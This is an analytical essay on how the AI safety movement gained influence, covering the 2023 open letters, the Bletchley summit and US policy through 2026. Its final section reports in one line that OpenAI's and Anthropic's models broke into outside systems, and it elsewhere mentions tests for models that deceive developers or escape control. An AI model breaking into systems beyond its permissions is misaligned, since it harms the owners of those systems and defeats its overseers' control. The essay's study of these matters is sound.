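Coxon didn't need a donor to pay for an audience. PauseAI had spent less than $600,000 in three years, less than a thousandth of the total grants in the dataset of the field's history. Large grants therefore can't directly explain the surge of attention in September 2026.

They may explain part of what happened next. The well-funded Future of Life Institute had given PauseAI money to hire staff. Before Coxon resigned, Da Rui and Fournes argued that a movement must build its capacity before an opportunity arrives, and warned that PauseAI's funds would run out in October. If the resignation had come a few months later, there might have been fewer people to organize a protest.

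People had also been writing about AI safety for two decades, so Coxon could refer to the danger in a few sentences and be understood. The ideas in that writing were the "organized protest ideology" that Walsh thought made groups easier to form.

But recruitment after a shock is poor evidence that those ideas are persuasive on their merits. Someone who joined PauseAI that September may have examined the argument, or may have trusted an insider who had given up his shares. The argument had stayed much the same, and Coxon's audience grew because of who he was and what had happened that summer.

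## The open letters of 2023 and the framing of the risk

Decades before Coxon resigned, sociologists of framing had recognized that a message's persuasiveness depends partly on who delivers it. People in AI safety had been gathering endorsements from prominent people since 2015, mostly through open letters.

### Diagnosis, remedy and motive

In 1988 David Snow and Robert Benford divided framing into three tasks: diagnostic (the problem and who or what is to blame), prognostic (the remedy) and motivational (the reason to act). Motivational framing is a separate task because someone can accept the diagnosis and the remedy and still take no action.

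Members of social movements often disagree about who or what to blame for a problem. Benford and Snow (2000), in *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, describe American peace groups of the 1980s that agreed on the danger of nuclear war but fought over its cause. Some blamed runaway technology, others the defense industry, capitalism or the Soviet Union. When activists stressed how severe and urgent the threat was, they also felt less able to do anything about it, and they kept going by appealing to duty.

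Snow and Benford say that a frame "resonates" if its audience finds it credible and relevant to their lives. Credibility depends on whether a group's actions match its claims, whether events seem to support those claims, and how much the audience trusts the speaker. Relevance, which Snow and Benford call salience, depends on whether the message concerns beliefs people hold dear, matches their daily experience, and fits stories already familiar in their culture.

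A frame can meet all these conditions and still be false, because the evidence only has to convince the people who join. Benford and Snow's example is Heaven's Gate, a religious group whose members killed themselves because they believed a spacecraft was following a comet.

Polletta and Chen (2011) summarize the usual view that clear, focused and coherent frames work best. Some evidence suggests that completeness also helps. Daniel Cress and Snow studied 15 organizations of homeless people in eight US cities and found that success most consistently involved a well-developed diagnosis or remedy. By that standard, a statement that assigned no blame and proposed no remedy should have done badly.

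### From Puerto Rico to superintelligence

The precedent for the 2023 letters was a letter from a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. According to *Activism by the AI Community*, more than 8,000 people signed its call for safe and beneficial AI, which came with a research agenda. The letter made no accusations and proposed more research, which AI researchers had little reason to oppose. It also helped change Karnofsky's mind about who counted as an expert.

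Three later texts asked for very different things: the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, and the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement on superintelligence.

| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 | Superintelligence statement, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | AI labs are in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody understands | AI could cause human extinction; no culprit | None in the statement; the launch announcement blamed AI companies |
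| Remedy | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, with a government moratorium if necessary | None, beyond treating the risk as a global priority | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it |
| Signatories | 31,810, including Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak | More than 350 at launch, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | About 134,000, including Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry |
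| What followed | Heavy publicity, but no pause | UN proposals within two weeks and a British summit that November | More signatures, but no prohibition |

The pause letter performed all three of Snow and Benford's tasks. It also raised several worries, including propaganda, lost jobs and loss of control, so people could sign for different reasons. The first work cited in its notes was a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, who are among the best-known critics of AI safety. To motivate people, the institute pointed out that society had already paused other dangerous technologies, such as human cloning, which was a sensible answer to the helplessness Benford had found among peace activists.

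Many signatories didn't believe much of the letter. For *Why They're Worried*, a paper for an MIT course, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories and heard from 37. Almost none had expected a six-month pause, and most did not share the apocalyptic fears expressed in the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and another signatory hadn't read all of it. Respondents signed because they thought AI was moving too fast and wanted regulators and the public to notice, or because they hoped to give companies an excuse to be cautious.

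The sample is small, and Struckman and Kupiec admit that it is biased. Even so, their findings are a good reason not to assume that the argument about extinction risk had persuaded every expert listed.

### Why the company heads signed

Ten weeks after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, Roose (2023) reported that more than 350 people working in AI had signed it.

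Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said the statement was kept short because a longer text could bury the main point and "people might object to small details". Sam Altman of OpenAI had objected to the pause letter because it lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, observes that the 22-word statement was hardly more nuanced, but it did not call for a pause. He thinks the lack of detail was a big part of its appeal to company leaders, because it made their technology sound powerful without limiting what they could do.

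The missing culprit probably helped too. A chief executive could sign without accusing their own company of anything.

The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war made an abstract danger more familiar. Most readers had just lived through COVID-19, and worrying about nuclear weapons was widely seen as reasonable. Governments already work on both problems, so the comparison implied government action without specifying any. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Hendrycks went beyond what signatories had to endorse and called for the kind of international cooperation that had reduced nuclear risks.

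The center also wanted to create "common knowledge" that experts were worried. A researcher who is afraid of AI may keep quiet if they think their colleagues will laugh. They can speak more easily once they know that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, have signed, and that everyone else knows it too. This helped a field that most academics had regarded as fringe.

The statement's drawback was that its signatories promised nothing. Company heads could sign it and keep training larger models without breaking their word. This also hurt the statement's credibility, which depended partly on whether signatories acted as though they believed it. The peace movement had recruited people such as Daniel Ellsberg who had left the defense establishment, whereas Altman and his fellow executives were still building the technology they warned about. Their signatures could therefore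 be seen as either a brave admission or advertising.

Besides the change in wording, Hinton had left Google between March and May, and the pause letter had made the subject more respectable. The 2025 statement offers a rough check on whether length mattered, because it was nearly as short as the extinction statement but called for a prohibition. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Wozniak among the statement's prominent supporters, but none of the three company heads. Length alone, then, probably didn't keep them from signing the pause letter. They may have wanted to protect their businesses, or they may have feared extinction and still thought a ban was the wrong answer.

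The 2025 statement's demand was short, but signatories disagreed about what it meant. One, writing in Asia Times, described the statement as an unequivocal call for a global ban. Another, Stuart Russell, said it only required adequate safety measures and was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense".

The Future of Life Institute released a poll with the statement to show that the public agreed. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that 95% of Americans didn't want a race to superintelligence, but the poll had found that 5% supported the current state of unregulated development, which is a different claim. More relevantly, 64% opposed developing superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable.

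### The charge of distraction

Benford called attempts to rebut or undermine a movement's account of a problem counterframing. In 2023, critics offered the counterframe that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does and serves the companies that cause it. Bender wrote that people should worry about what corporations were doing in the name of AI, "not abt Skynet", the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that the editors of *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". An essayist in *Undark* asked why "Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork", and suggested that warning of a hypothetical threat costs companies far less than fixing present harms.

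*Nature*'s editors didn't deny that AI was dangerous, but they offered a different diagnosis, with an identifiable culprit and existing victims. The extinction statement had neither. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) collects further accusations, including that signatories hoped to shut out competitors. It also cites a poll of 2,407 Americans in which 59% backed the 2023 letters, so the counterframe hadn't won over most of the public. But *Measuring the Machine* treats the pause letter and the extinction statement as one thing, and it is unclear which one respondents supported.

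Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, find the distraction charge largely unsupported. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains this better than warnings of extinction do. They also note that companies in dangerous industries, such as tobacco, usually play down the risks. Politicians also kept working on present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses, and California passed laws against deepfakes.

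These examples show that present harms still got attention, but not how much more they would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be some trade-offs. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which organized two of the three texts.

### What the headlines did

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the charge directly. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi 2025) reports three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. One group read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various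 outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

The first group generally did not become less worried about bias, misinformation and lost jobs, which suggests that warnings about extinction did not distract people from these problems. The warnings raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the first experiment, they also raised concern about AI's ability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points.

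One result did support the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The effect narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. It did not reappear in the third and largest experiment, where the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction. Across the experiments, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

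This is good evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make people forget about present harms. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of coverage, and by 2024 many people in the control group had probably already heard the extinction warnings. A participant can also rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a legislator who spends a week on one has a week less for the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, regulation and institutions' agendas.

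Hoes and Gilardi also did not test whether warnings about extinction benefit the companies. A warning can help a company without making anyone less worried about bias, for example if officials conclude that its executives are the experts to consult.

### Arguments, packaging and messengers

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised theirs, and 20% lowered it. If AI safety spread mainly because its arguments were sound, we might expect experts to be the easiest to convince, since they are best able to judge those arguments.

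The argument could still be right. The experts had presumably heard it before, and some may already have thought the risk very high. The audience was also unusual, with a median estimate of 70% after the event. But newcomers changed their minds at a single event, before they had much chance to check what they heard.

Money can influence which frame a movement adopts. Benford and Snow cite Steve Valocchi's finding that the American civil rights movement settled on a "rights" frame because of who controlled funding, who had friends in the political elite and whom that elite repressed, not because the frame resonated most. The AI letters also needed some resources. The Future of Life Institute approached hundreds of researchers weeks before publishing the pause letter, and the Center for AI Safety confirmed its signatories by email or through personal contact.

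The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement but not the pause letter. Both texts rested on much the same fear, but the extinction statement asked for less and blamed nobody. Framing theory can therefore account for their choice without the circular reasoning that Benford criticized. Money does not explain it, since the Future of Life Institute had received $665 million two years before its pause letter and still did not get their signatures.

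Framing theory therefore favors ideas over money as an explanation of the letters' success, but it emphasizes how the ideas were presented more than whether they were sound. A sound argument may help, but in the spring of 2023 the same argument gained powerful supporters when it was presented without the demands, and it reached the public with the names of famous scientists attached.

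## The Bletchley Park summit and expert influence

Yoshua Bengio signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement in the spring of 2023. By September he was on the advisory board of a British government taskforce. Framing theory helps explain why the public listened to famous scientists, but it is less useful for explaining why ministers gave some of them official roles. Peter Haas developed the theory of epistemic communities to explain that kind of influence.

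### How experts gain influence

The recognized experts who make up an epistemic community can come from different disciplines, but Haas requires them to have four things in common:

- values that give them a reason to act
- beliefs about what causes the problem, and so about what different policies would do
- tests of validity, meaning standards for deciding which claims about the subject to accept
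- a policy project to which they apply their expertise, presumably because they think it will improve people's lives

This combination separates these experts from other groups. Haas counts economists as a profession because they share methods but not political goals, though a school such as the Keynesians could be an epistemic community. Social movements have common goals, but in his scheme their knowledge base is disputed or absent. He also expects that if evidence undermined the causal beliefs of an epistemic community, its members would withdraw from the policy debate, while an interest group would carry on.

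Experts' influence begins with uncertainty among officials, who often notice it only in a crisis. The specialists they consult define the problem, which can rule out some options before ministers have considered them. Some specialists later take posts in ministries and international bodies, where their views can outlast the crisis.

Politicians may also want advice for less innocent reasons, such as to justify a policy they have already chosen or to have someone to blame if it fails. Haas thinks even advisers hired for these reasons can steer policy in directions the politicians did not intend.

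His model case is the treaty that protects the ozone layer. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials at the UN Environment Programme and the US Environmental Protection Agency pressed for controls. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut their use of the main CFCs by half. British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, but researchers had not firmly established its cause when the negotiators signed.

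The strongest evidence that expertise mattered in this case comes from industry. Haas reports that a company's atmospheric scientists stuck to their conclusions even though these went against its immediate economic needs.

### Britain in 2023

The British government began 2023 with a relaxed policy on AI. A white paper that March left AI to existing regulators and barely mentioned threats to humanity's existence. In April ministers announced the £100 million taskforce, but they wanted it to build Britain's capacity to develop and use large AI models as well as to make such models safe.

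The government's priorities changed over the next two months. On May 24 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic at Downing Street, and the statement issued afterward referred to existential threats. Two weeks later, on a visit to Washington, Sunak announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. He soon added that he wanted the country to be the home of AI safety regulation.

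Sunak chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair the taskforce. Hogarth had published an essay in the *Financial Times* that April calling for a slowdown in the race to "God-like AI", and had invested his own money in Anthropic and many other AI companies. Matt Clifford, co-founder of a firm that invests in startups, and the diplomat Jonathan Black led the preparations for the summit.

Hogarth recruited heavily from AI safety. Besides Bengio, the advisory board included Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI. Yarin Gal of Oxford became research director, and the AI professor David Krueger also joined. Jade Leung came from OpenAI's governance team. The first outside partners included the Center for AI Safety and ARC Evals, which became METR. But the advisory board also had members from the security services, including the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence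 agency.

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration together with the European Union. They recognized a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models and agreed to work together to understand it. The declaration created no legal obligations. In a separate agreement that did not include China, several governments and leading companies supported government testing of new models before release.

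Ahmed objected that the idea of safety behind the summit ignored people who had already lost welfare benefits or asylum claims because of faulty AI. The criticism is too harsh on the declaration, which also mentions bias and privacy, but it is fairer about the guest list and agenda. More than 100 organizations and individuals, including trade unions and digital rights groups, complained in an open letter that the summit had shut out the people AI affected most.

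### What the summit left behind

Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, the first body of its kind, and other countries soon founded their own. Its staff test advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and look for ways around the safeguards that companies build in. *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (2025), a paper on AI governance, credits the AI safety community's success partly to tests that give measurable results and partly to proposals that officials could add to existing rules.

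The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific assessment, now called the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chaired. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and a second in February 2026. About 100 experts contributed to the first full report, with advice from a panel nominated by 30 countries and several international organizations.

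According to Ahmed, the summit was meant to explore an international body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The report is the summit's closest equivalent, but governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, while Bengio and the other writers had the final say over theirs. The report summarizes evidence and does not recommend policies.

Sunak lost office in July 2024, which tested whether the experts' influence depended on him. The new Labour government kept the AI Safety Institute but renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The institute continued its research on the loss of control over AI, and in July 2025 it launched a fund for outside work on alignment.

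The institute still has no power to block a model's release, and companies give it access voluntarily. It survived a change of governing party, which fits Haas's expectation that experts keep their influence once they hold government posts. The change of name shows that politicians still decided how to present the work.

### Four sites of knowledge

Ahmed was already studying how AI safety had become influential while the British taskforce was forming. Princeton's technology policy center, CITP, lists Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang as collaborators. The group published its paper in 2024.

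Ahmed explained on an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, that the group began its survey of grants in spring 2022 with the FTX Future Fund. The group also read the foundational texts of existential risk studies and traced links among the communities that used them. From this work, they described four sites where the AI safety field produces and spreads its knowledge.

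The first site is the web forums and career advice services through which many recruits enter the field. Another is forecasting, where organizations hire professionals to predict, for example, when a model will reach a given score on a test. If the model reaches that score earlier than predicted, some people in the field conclude that AI is advancing faster than safety work, which becomes an argument for more funding. The remaining sites are safety research, on subjects from alignment to cybersecurity, and the prize competitions that reward it.

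Grants are an imperfect way to find a community because some recipients did not belong to it. In an interview with Tech Policy Press (Hendrix, 2024, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*), Ahmed said that the Future Fund had paid for computer science professors to take a semester off teaching. The professors thought of the money as just another grant. Such people may have added to the field's output without sharing its beliefs.

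The four sites make up what Ahmed and her colleagues call AI safety's "epistemic culture". They took the term from the sociologist Karin Knorr-Cetina, who compared laboratories in particle physics and molecular biology and found that the two sciences produced knowledge very differently. Even astrologers have an epistemic culture in this sense, but they lack the recognized expertise that Haas requires of an epistemic community.

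Ahmed and her colleagues use both terms, but their method suits the first much better. Grants, forum posts and prize rules are good evidence of how people in AI safety decide what to believe. Studying how a minister chose which experts to trust would require government records or interviews with officials instead.

### Scoring AI safety

The scores below are a new application of Haas's four criteria, since Haas was not writing about AI and Ahmed's group did not use the criteria. The scores depend on who counts as a member of the epistemic community. One column covers people who work to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI, and the other covers AI researchers as a whole, whom *Activism by the AI Community* treated as the epistemic community.

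| Criterion | People in AI safety | AI researchers as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Shared values | Strong: preventing a catastrophe comes first | Weak: some care most about scientific progress, others about present harms |
| Shared causal beliefs | Partial: AI could escape human control, but they disagree about how and how soon | Weak: some researchers find the idea implausible |
| Shared tests of validity | Weak: forum debate, forecasts and experiments, with little independent checking | Moderate: public benchmarks and peer review |
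| Common policy project | Partial: wide support for testing models, but a split over pausing development | Weak |

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) offers some support for the low score for tests of validity. Navaie examined ten papers on alignment and related safety work. Nine discussed their own limitations at some length, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. The sample is tiny and Navaie scored the papers alone, but he calculates that the true share of papers with independent checks is unlikely to be above 28%.

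Haas requires only that a community share its standards, even if they are poor, so a field whose members all trusted forum comments would qualify. But people in AI safety differ over what should count as evidence. Some give great weight to philosophical arguments about systems that don't exist yet, while others want experiments on current models.

Many outsiders would reject the field's approach to evidence altogether. Navaie argues that safety researchers must concentrate on the worst outcomes, since a system that works 99.9% of the time could still cause a disaster. In *AI going rogue*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) want attention to shift from the worst imaginable consequences to the ways people and institutions actually use AI, a disagreement that more data on existing models would not settle.

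### Experts who disagree

The main difficulty in applying Haas's theory to Bletchley is that experts disagree about catastrophic risk. Atmospheric scientists eventually had measurements of the ozone hole, but nobody can measure the chance that a future AI will escape human control. Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio warn of human extinction, while LeCun has dismissed the fear as ridiculous.

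Opinion among less famous researchers varies just as much. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5%. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of respondents put it at 10% or higher. People who already worried about AI may have been more likely to reply, and a published AI researcher isn't necessarily an expert on extinction. The survey does show that many AI researchers outside the safety field took the possibility seriously, though they were far from a consensus.

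Haas notes that when evidence is ambiguous and experts form rival camps, the outcome tends to depend more on politics than on technical merit. By that standard, Bletchley looks like a poor example of his theory.

One reply is that an epistemic community only has to agree internally, as the Keynesians did not need every economist on their side. It can even tolerate a fair amount of disagreement among its own members. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, found that the American experts who promoted nuclear arms control were several factions, united mainly against common rivals. *Activism by the AI Community* records doubts about whether experts on military AI are coherent enough to match what nuclear scientists and strategists achieved in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, but on Adler's account those earlier experts were not very coherent either.

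AI safety experts seem to have been divided at the time of the summit. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) draws on interviews with 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024, both before and after the summit. The interviewer asked them to give their own views without deferring to others, and found more disagreement than an outsider might expect.

Agreement among AI safety researchers can't explain why ministers listened to them in particular, since any like-minded group can agree internally. Haas would point to the members' training and prestige. But in 2023 much of the prestige came from Hinton and Bengio, who had earned it by making neural networks work, not by studying how to control them. Haas's theory works best when the people who agree also have the authority, but here the agreement came from the small field of AI safety and the authority from the much larger field of AI research,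 where opinion was split.

British officials knew about the split. A government discussion paper published just before the summit noted that many experts thought an existential threat from AI very unlikely, and concluded only that there wasn't enough evidence to rule one out. Far more experts could accept that conclusion than a prediction of disaster. It was enough to justify a testing program but not a pause, and Sunak said that week that he would not rush to regulate.

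### Donors, companies and access

A rival explanation is that donors and companies gave AI safety's experts their access to government. The order of events gives this some support, since Sunak met the three company heads before he appointed Hogarth and before the Center for AI Safety published its statement. Open Philanthropy had funded both the Center for AI Safety and the organization that housed ARC Evals.

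The government's choices also suited the companies, though this doesn't prove that the companies wrote the policy. Like the extinction statement, the Bletchley Declaration left out the moratorium that the pause letter called for, and voluntary testing places little burden on a company.

Governments also had practical reasons to talk to AI companies. *The Influence of Epistemic Communities on International Political Negotiations* (2023), a study of space debris, cites David Toke's objection to Haas that experts may not have better solutions than officials, because officials deal with a problem every day as it develops. With AI in 2023, the companies' engineers had that daily contact. A government that wanted to test an unreleased model also needed permission from the company that made it.

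Company influence does not easily explain the taskforce's change of direction. In April ministers had wanted Britain to develop capacity in large models, which would have brought the technology industry many contracts. By the autumn, the taskforce was mainly examining such models for danger. This is close to Haas's prediction that advisers change a government's view of its own interests. But Hogarth was an investor as well as a critic of the AI race, and the company heads had warned Sunak about the same dangers.

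Haas's method for separating these influences is slow but sensible. A researcher identifies the community's members and beliefs, traces what the members did, and finds the options that were dropped because of the community. The researcher then compares countries where the community was active with countries where it was not. For Britain, the most useful evidence would be drafts of the taskforce's goals between April and June 2023, with a record of who asked for each change.

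### Who can supply an expert

The dispute over ideas versus money should take into account how ministers find experts. After ChatGPT's release, many governments were unsure what they were dealing with and suddenly wanted advice. Few people outside the AI companies could test a model for dangerous abilities. Some of them were available because donors had funded organizations such as ARC Evals when few officials were interested.

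Ahmed gives money a larger role, telling Overthink that effective altruism and AI safety would not have shot to public attention without hundreds of millions of dollars from philanthropies. That may be true of the organizations, but it is less convincing for Bengio, whose standing came from decades of academic research, or for the taskforce, which taxpayers funded. Donors could increase the number of advisers available, but they couldn't make a minister recognize them as experts.

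The advisers' ideas determined what they looked for. Security officials alone might have built an institute that studied only hackers and weapons. People from AI safety added tests of whether a model would deceive its developers or escape their control, and the institute kept that research when its name changed.

British ministers could not themselves check the argument about losing control of AI, so they relied on the reputations of the people making it. The influence of these experts is not evidence that their ideas are true. Haas says explicitly that epistemic communities do not necessarily produce truth, and that he is concerned with their political influence, not with whether their advice is correct.

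## Washington from 2023 to 2026

Britain's AI Safety Institute survived a change of governing party with most of its research intact. The American institute, which the Biden administration announced in the same week as the Bletchley summit, fared worse. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and by June his commerce secretary had renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. AI safety's experts and donors had much the same views and money as before, but they faced a different government. Political opportunity theory is about the effects of such changes.

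### Why half-open governments see the most protest

The political scientist Peter Eisinger gave the theory an early test in 1973. He used newspapers to find 120 protests in 43 American cities over six months of 1968, and compared each city's protests with how easily its residents could influence the government. Protest was most common in cities whose governments were open in some ways and closed in others. Eisinger reasoned that people with good access to officials have easier ways to get what they want, while people with no access expect protest to fail or to bring punishment.

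Access is only one of McAdam's four dimensions. Unstable alliances among the powerful help a movement because rival leaders look for new supporters. Elite allies can sponsor its proposals or protect its members. Repression makes joining more dangerous, so a movement should grow more easily when the state cannot or will not use force.

John Kingdon, who studied how issues reach the US government's agenda, called brief openings for policy change "policy windows". He argued in his 1984 book that problems, proposals and politics develop mostly separately. A window opens when a problem becomes pressing or the political mood changes, and advocates with a proposal ready can then attach it to the problem. If they are slow, the window closes and they have to wait for another.

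### Hearings and an executive order

Congress was unusually receptive to AI safety in 2023. In May Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable models. Yoshua Bengio and Dario Amodei testified about catastrophic risks in July. That fall Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, held private forums where company heads, researchers, unions and civil rights groups advised senators.

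President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30. It required companies to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. Biden based these requirements on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defense. Some conservatives thought he was abusing emergency powers. Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden’s AI Overreach* (2024) announced a lawsuit seeking records on why he had invoked them.

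Kingdon's account fits this period well. ChatGPT had made the problem pressing, the White House wanted to act, and researchers, some at institutes that donors had supported for years, had already written proposals for testing and reporting. But the next president could cancel an executive order with a signature, and Congress did not pass a law to replace it.

### The fellows in congressional offices

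In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, the largest donor in AI safety, was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through a nonprofit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress toward long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict companies right away.

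Horizon replied that it did not promote particular policies or select fellows for their beliefs about long-term risk. The practice was also older than AI safety, as the American Association for the Advancement of Science has sent scientists to work in Congress since the 1970s. Politico later reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other technology companies had helped pay for the association's AI fellows. Congress has had few technical experts of its own since it closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, so free expertise appeals to its members.

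A fellow's placement in an office shows that they had access, but not that they changed anything. An office that asks for an AI fellow may already care about AI, and its staff decide what to do with the fellow's advice. A good test would compare offices that competed for the same fellow. If the offices that got a fellow later asked different questions at hearings or wrote different bills than the offices that didn't, the fellow would be a likely cause.

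The evidence is more direct for RAND, a think tank that received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023. In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND had helped write parts of Biden's executive order, including its reporting requirements. The White House probably listened to RAND because it has advised the US military since the 1940s and its chief executive, Jason Matheny, had recently worked in Biden's White House, rather than because of the grant. The money more likely affected which subjects RAND's researchers had time to study.

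After 2025 these connections became a disadvantage. Leicht's September 2025 essay, *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, reports that senior Trump administration officials were watching how AI safety's donors funded policy work, and readily dismissed advice they could link to the main funders.

### The reversal of 2025

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls the Biden policies "overreaching and harmful". In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

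The break was less complete than those speeches suggest. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was mostly about removing regulations and building infrastructure, but the summary in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* also lists interpretability, evaluations and protection against biological threats among the plan's priorities. Parts of AI safety's research agenda therefore remained in federal policy, even though the administration had little regard for its advocates.

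The administration had more trouble with the states, which had begun to pass their own AI laws. Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. Leicht attributes the ban's defeat to opposition that senators believed was genuinely popular, with Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn as its public faces. He says PauseAI's contribution was small by comparison. Common Dreams reports that in September a Republican congressman introduced a bill for a temporary moratorium on state regulation.

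Trump then tried to act without Congress, signing an executive order in December 2025 against state AI laws that his administration considered costly and inconsistent. The Justice Department later joined a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's AI law, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. That law targets discrimination, so the case mattered more for AI ethics than for AI safety.

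The government took its harshest measures against an AI company, Anthropic. In early 2026, according to Dawn's *Anthropic takes US govt to court over ‘security risk’ designation*, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hours later Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and told military contractors not to do business with it. Dawn reports that Anthropic had insisted that the military not use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The company sued, arguing that the government was punishing it for protected speech about AI safety policy. Because the dispute was also about a supplier's terms for selling to the Pentagon, it is an awkward example of a state repressing a movement.

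### A private review and a public Accord

The administration was taking more interest in dangerous models by the summer of 2026. By August 1 it had a voluntary framework for reviewing powerful models before their release, but Semafor reported that only a few people had seen it and that officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the discussions.

The secrecy brought together groups that seldom agree. Americans for Prosperity, which had objected to Biden's use of emergency powers, joined Public Citizen and others in asking the White House to publish the framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that members of Congress needed to see the framework in order to write laws on the most advanced AI.

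The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued several agencies for details of the AI model reviews. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* contends that officials were in effect deciding which companies could release their products, without any law allowing it. According to TechRadar, the White House answered that parts of the process had to stay secret and that some national security tests could contain classified information. Outsiders can't easily tell how voluntary the reviews are until they see the rules.

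On September 29, after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into outside systems, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that the order introducing the name did not change existing legal definitions.

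*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it morally binding and praised the companies' self-policing. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only a start. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance said the same day that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

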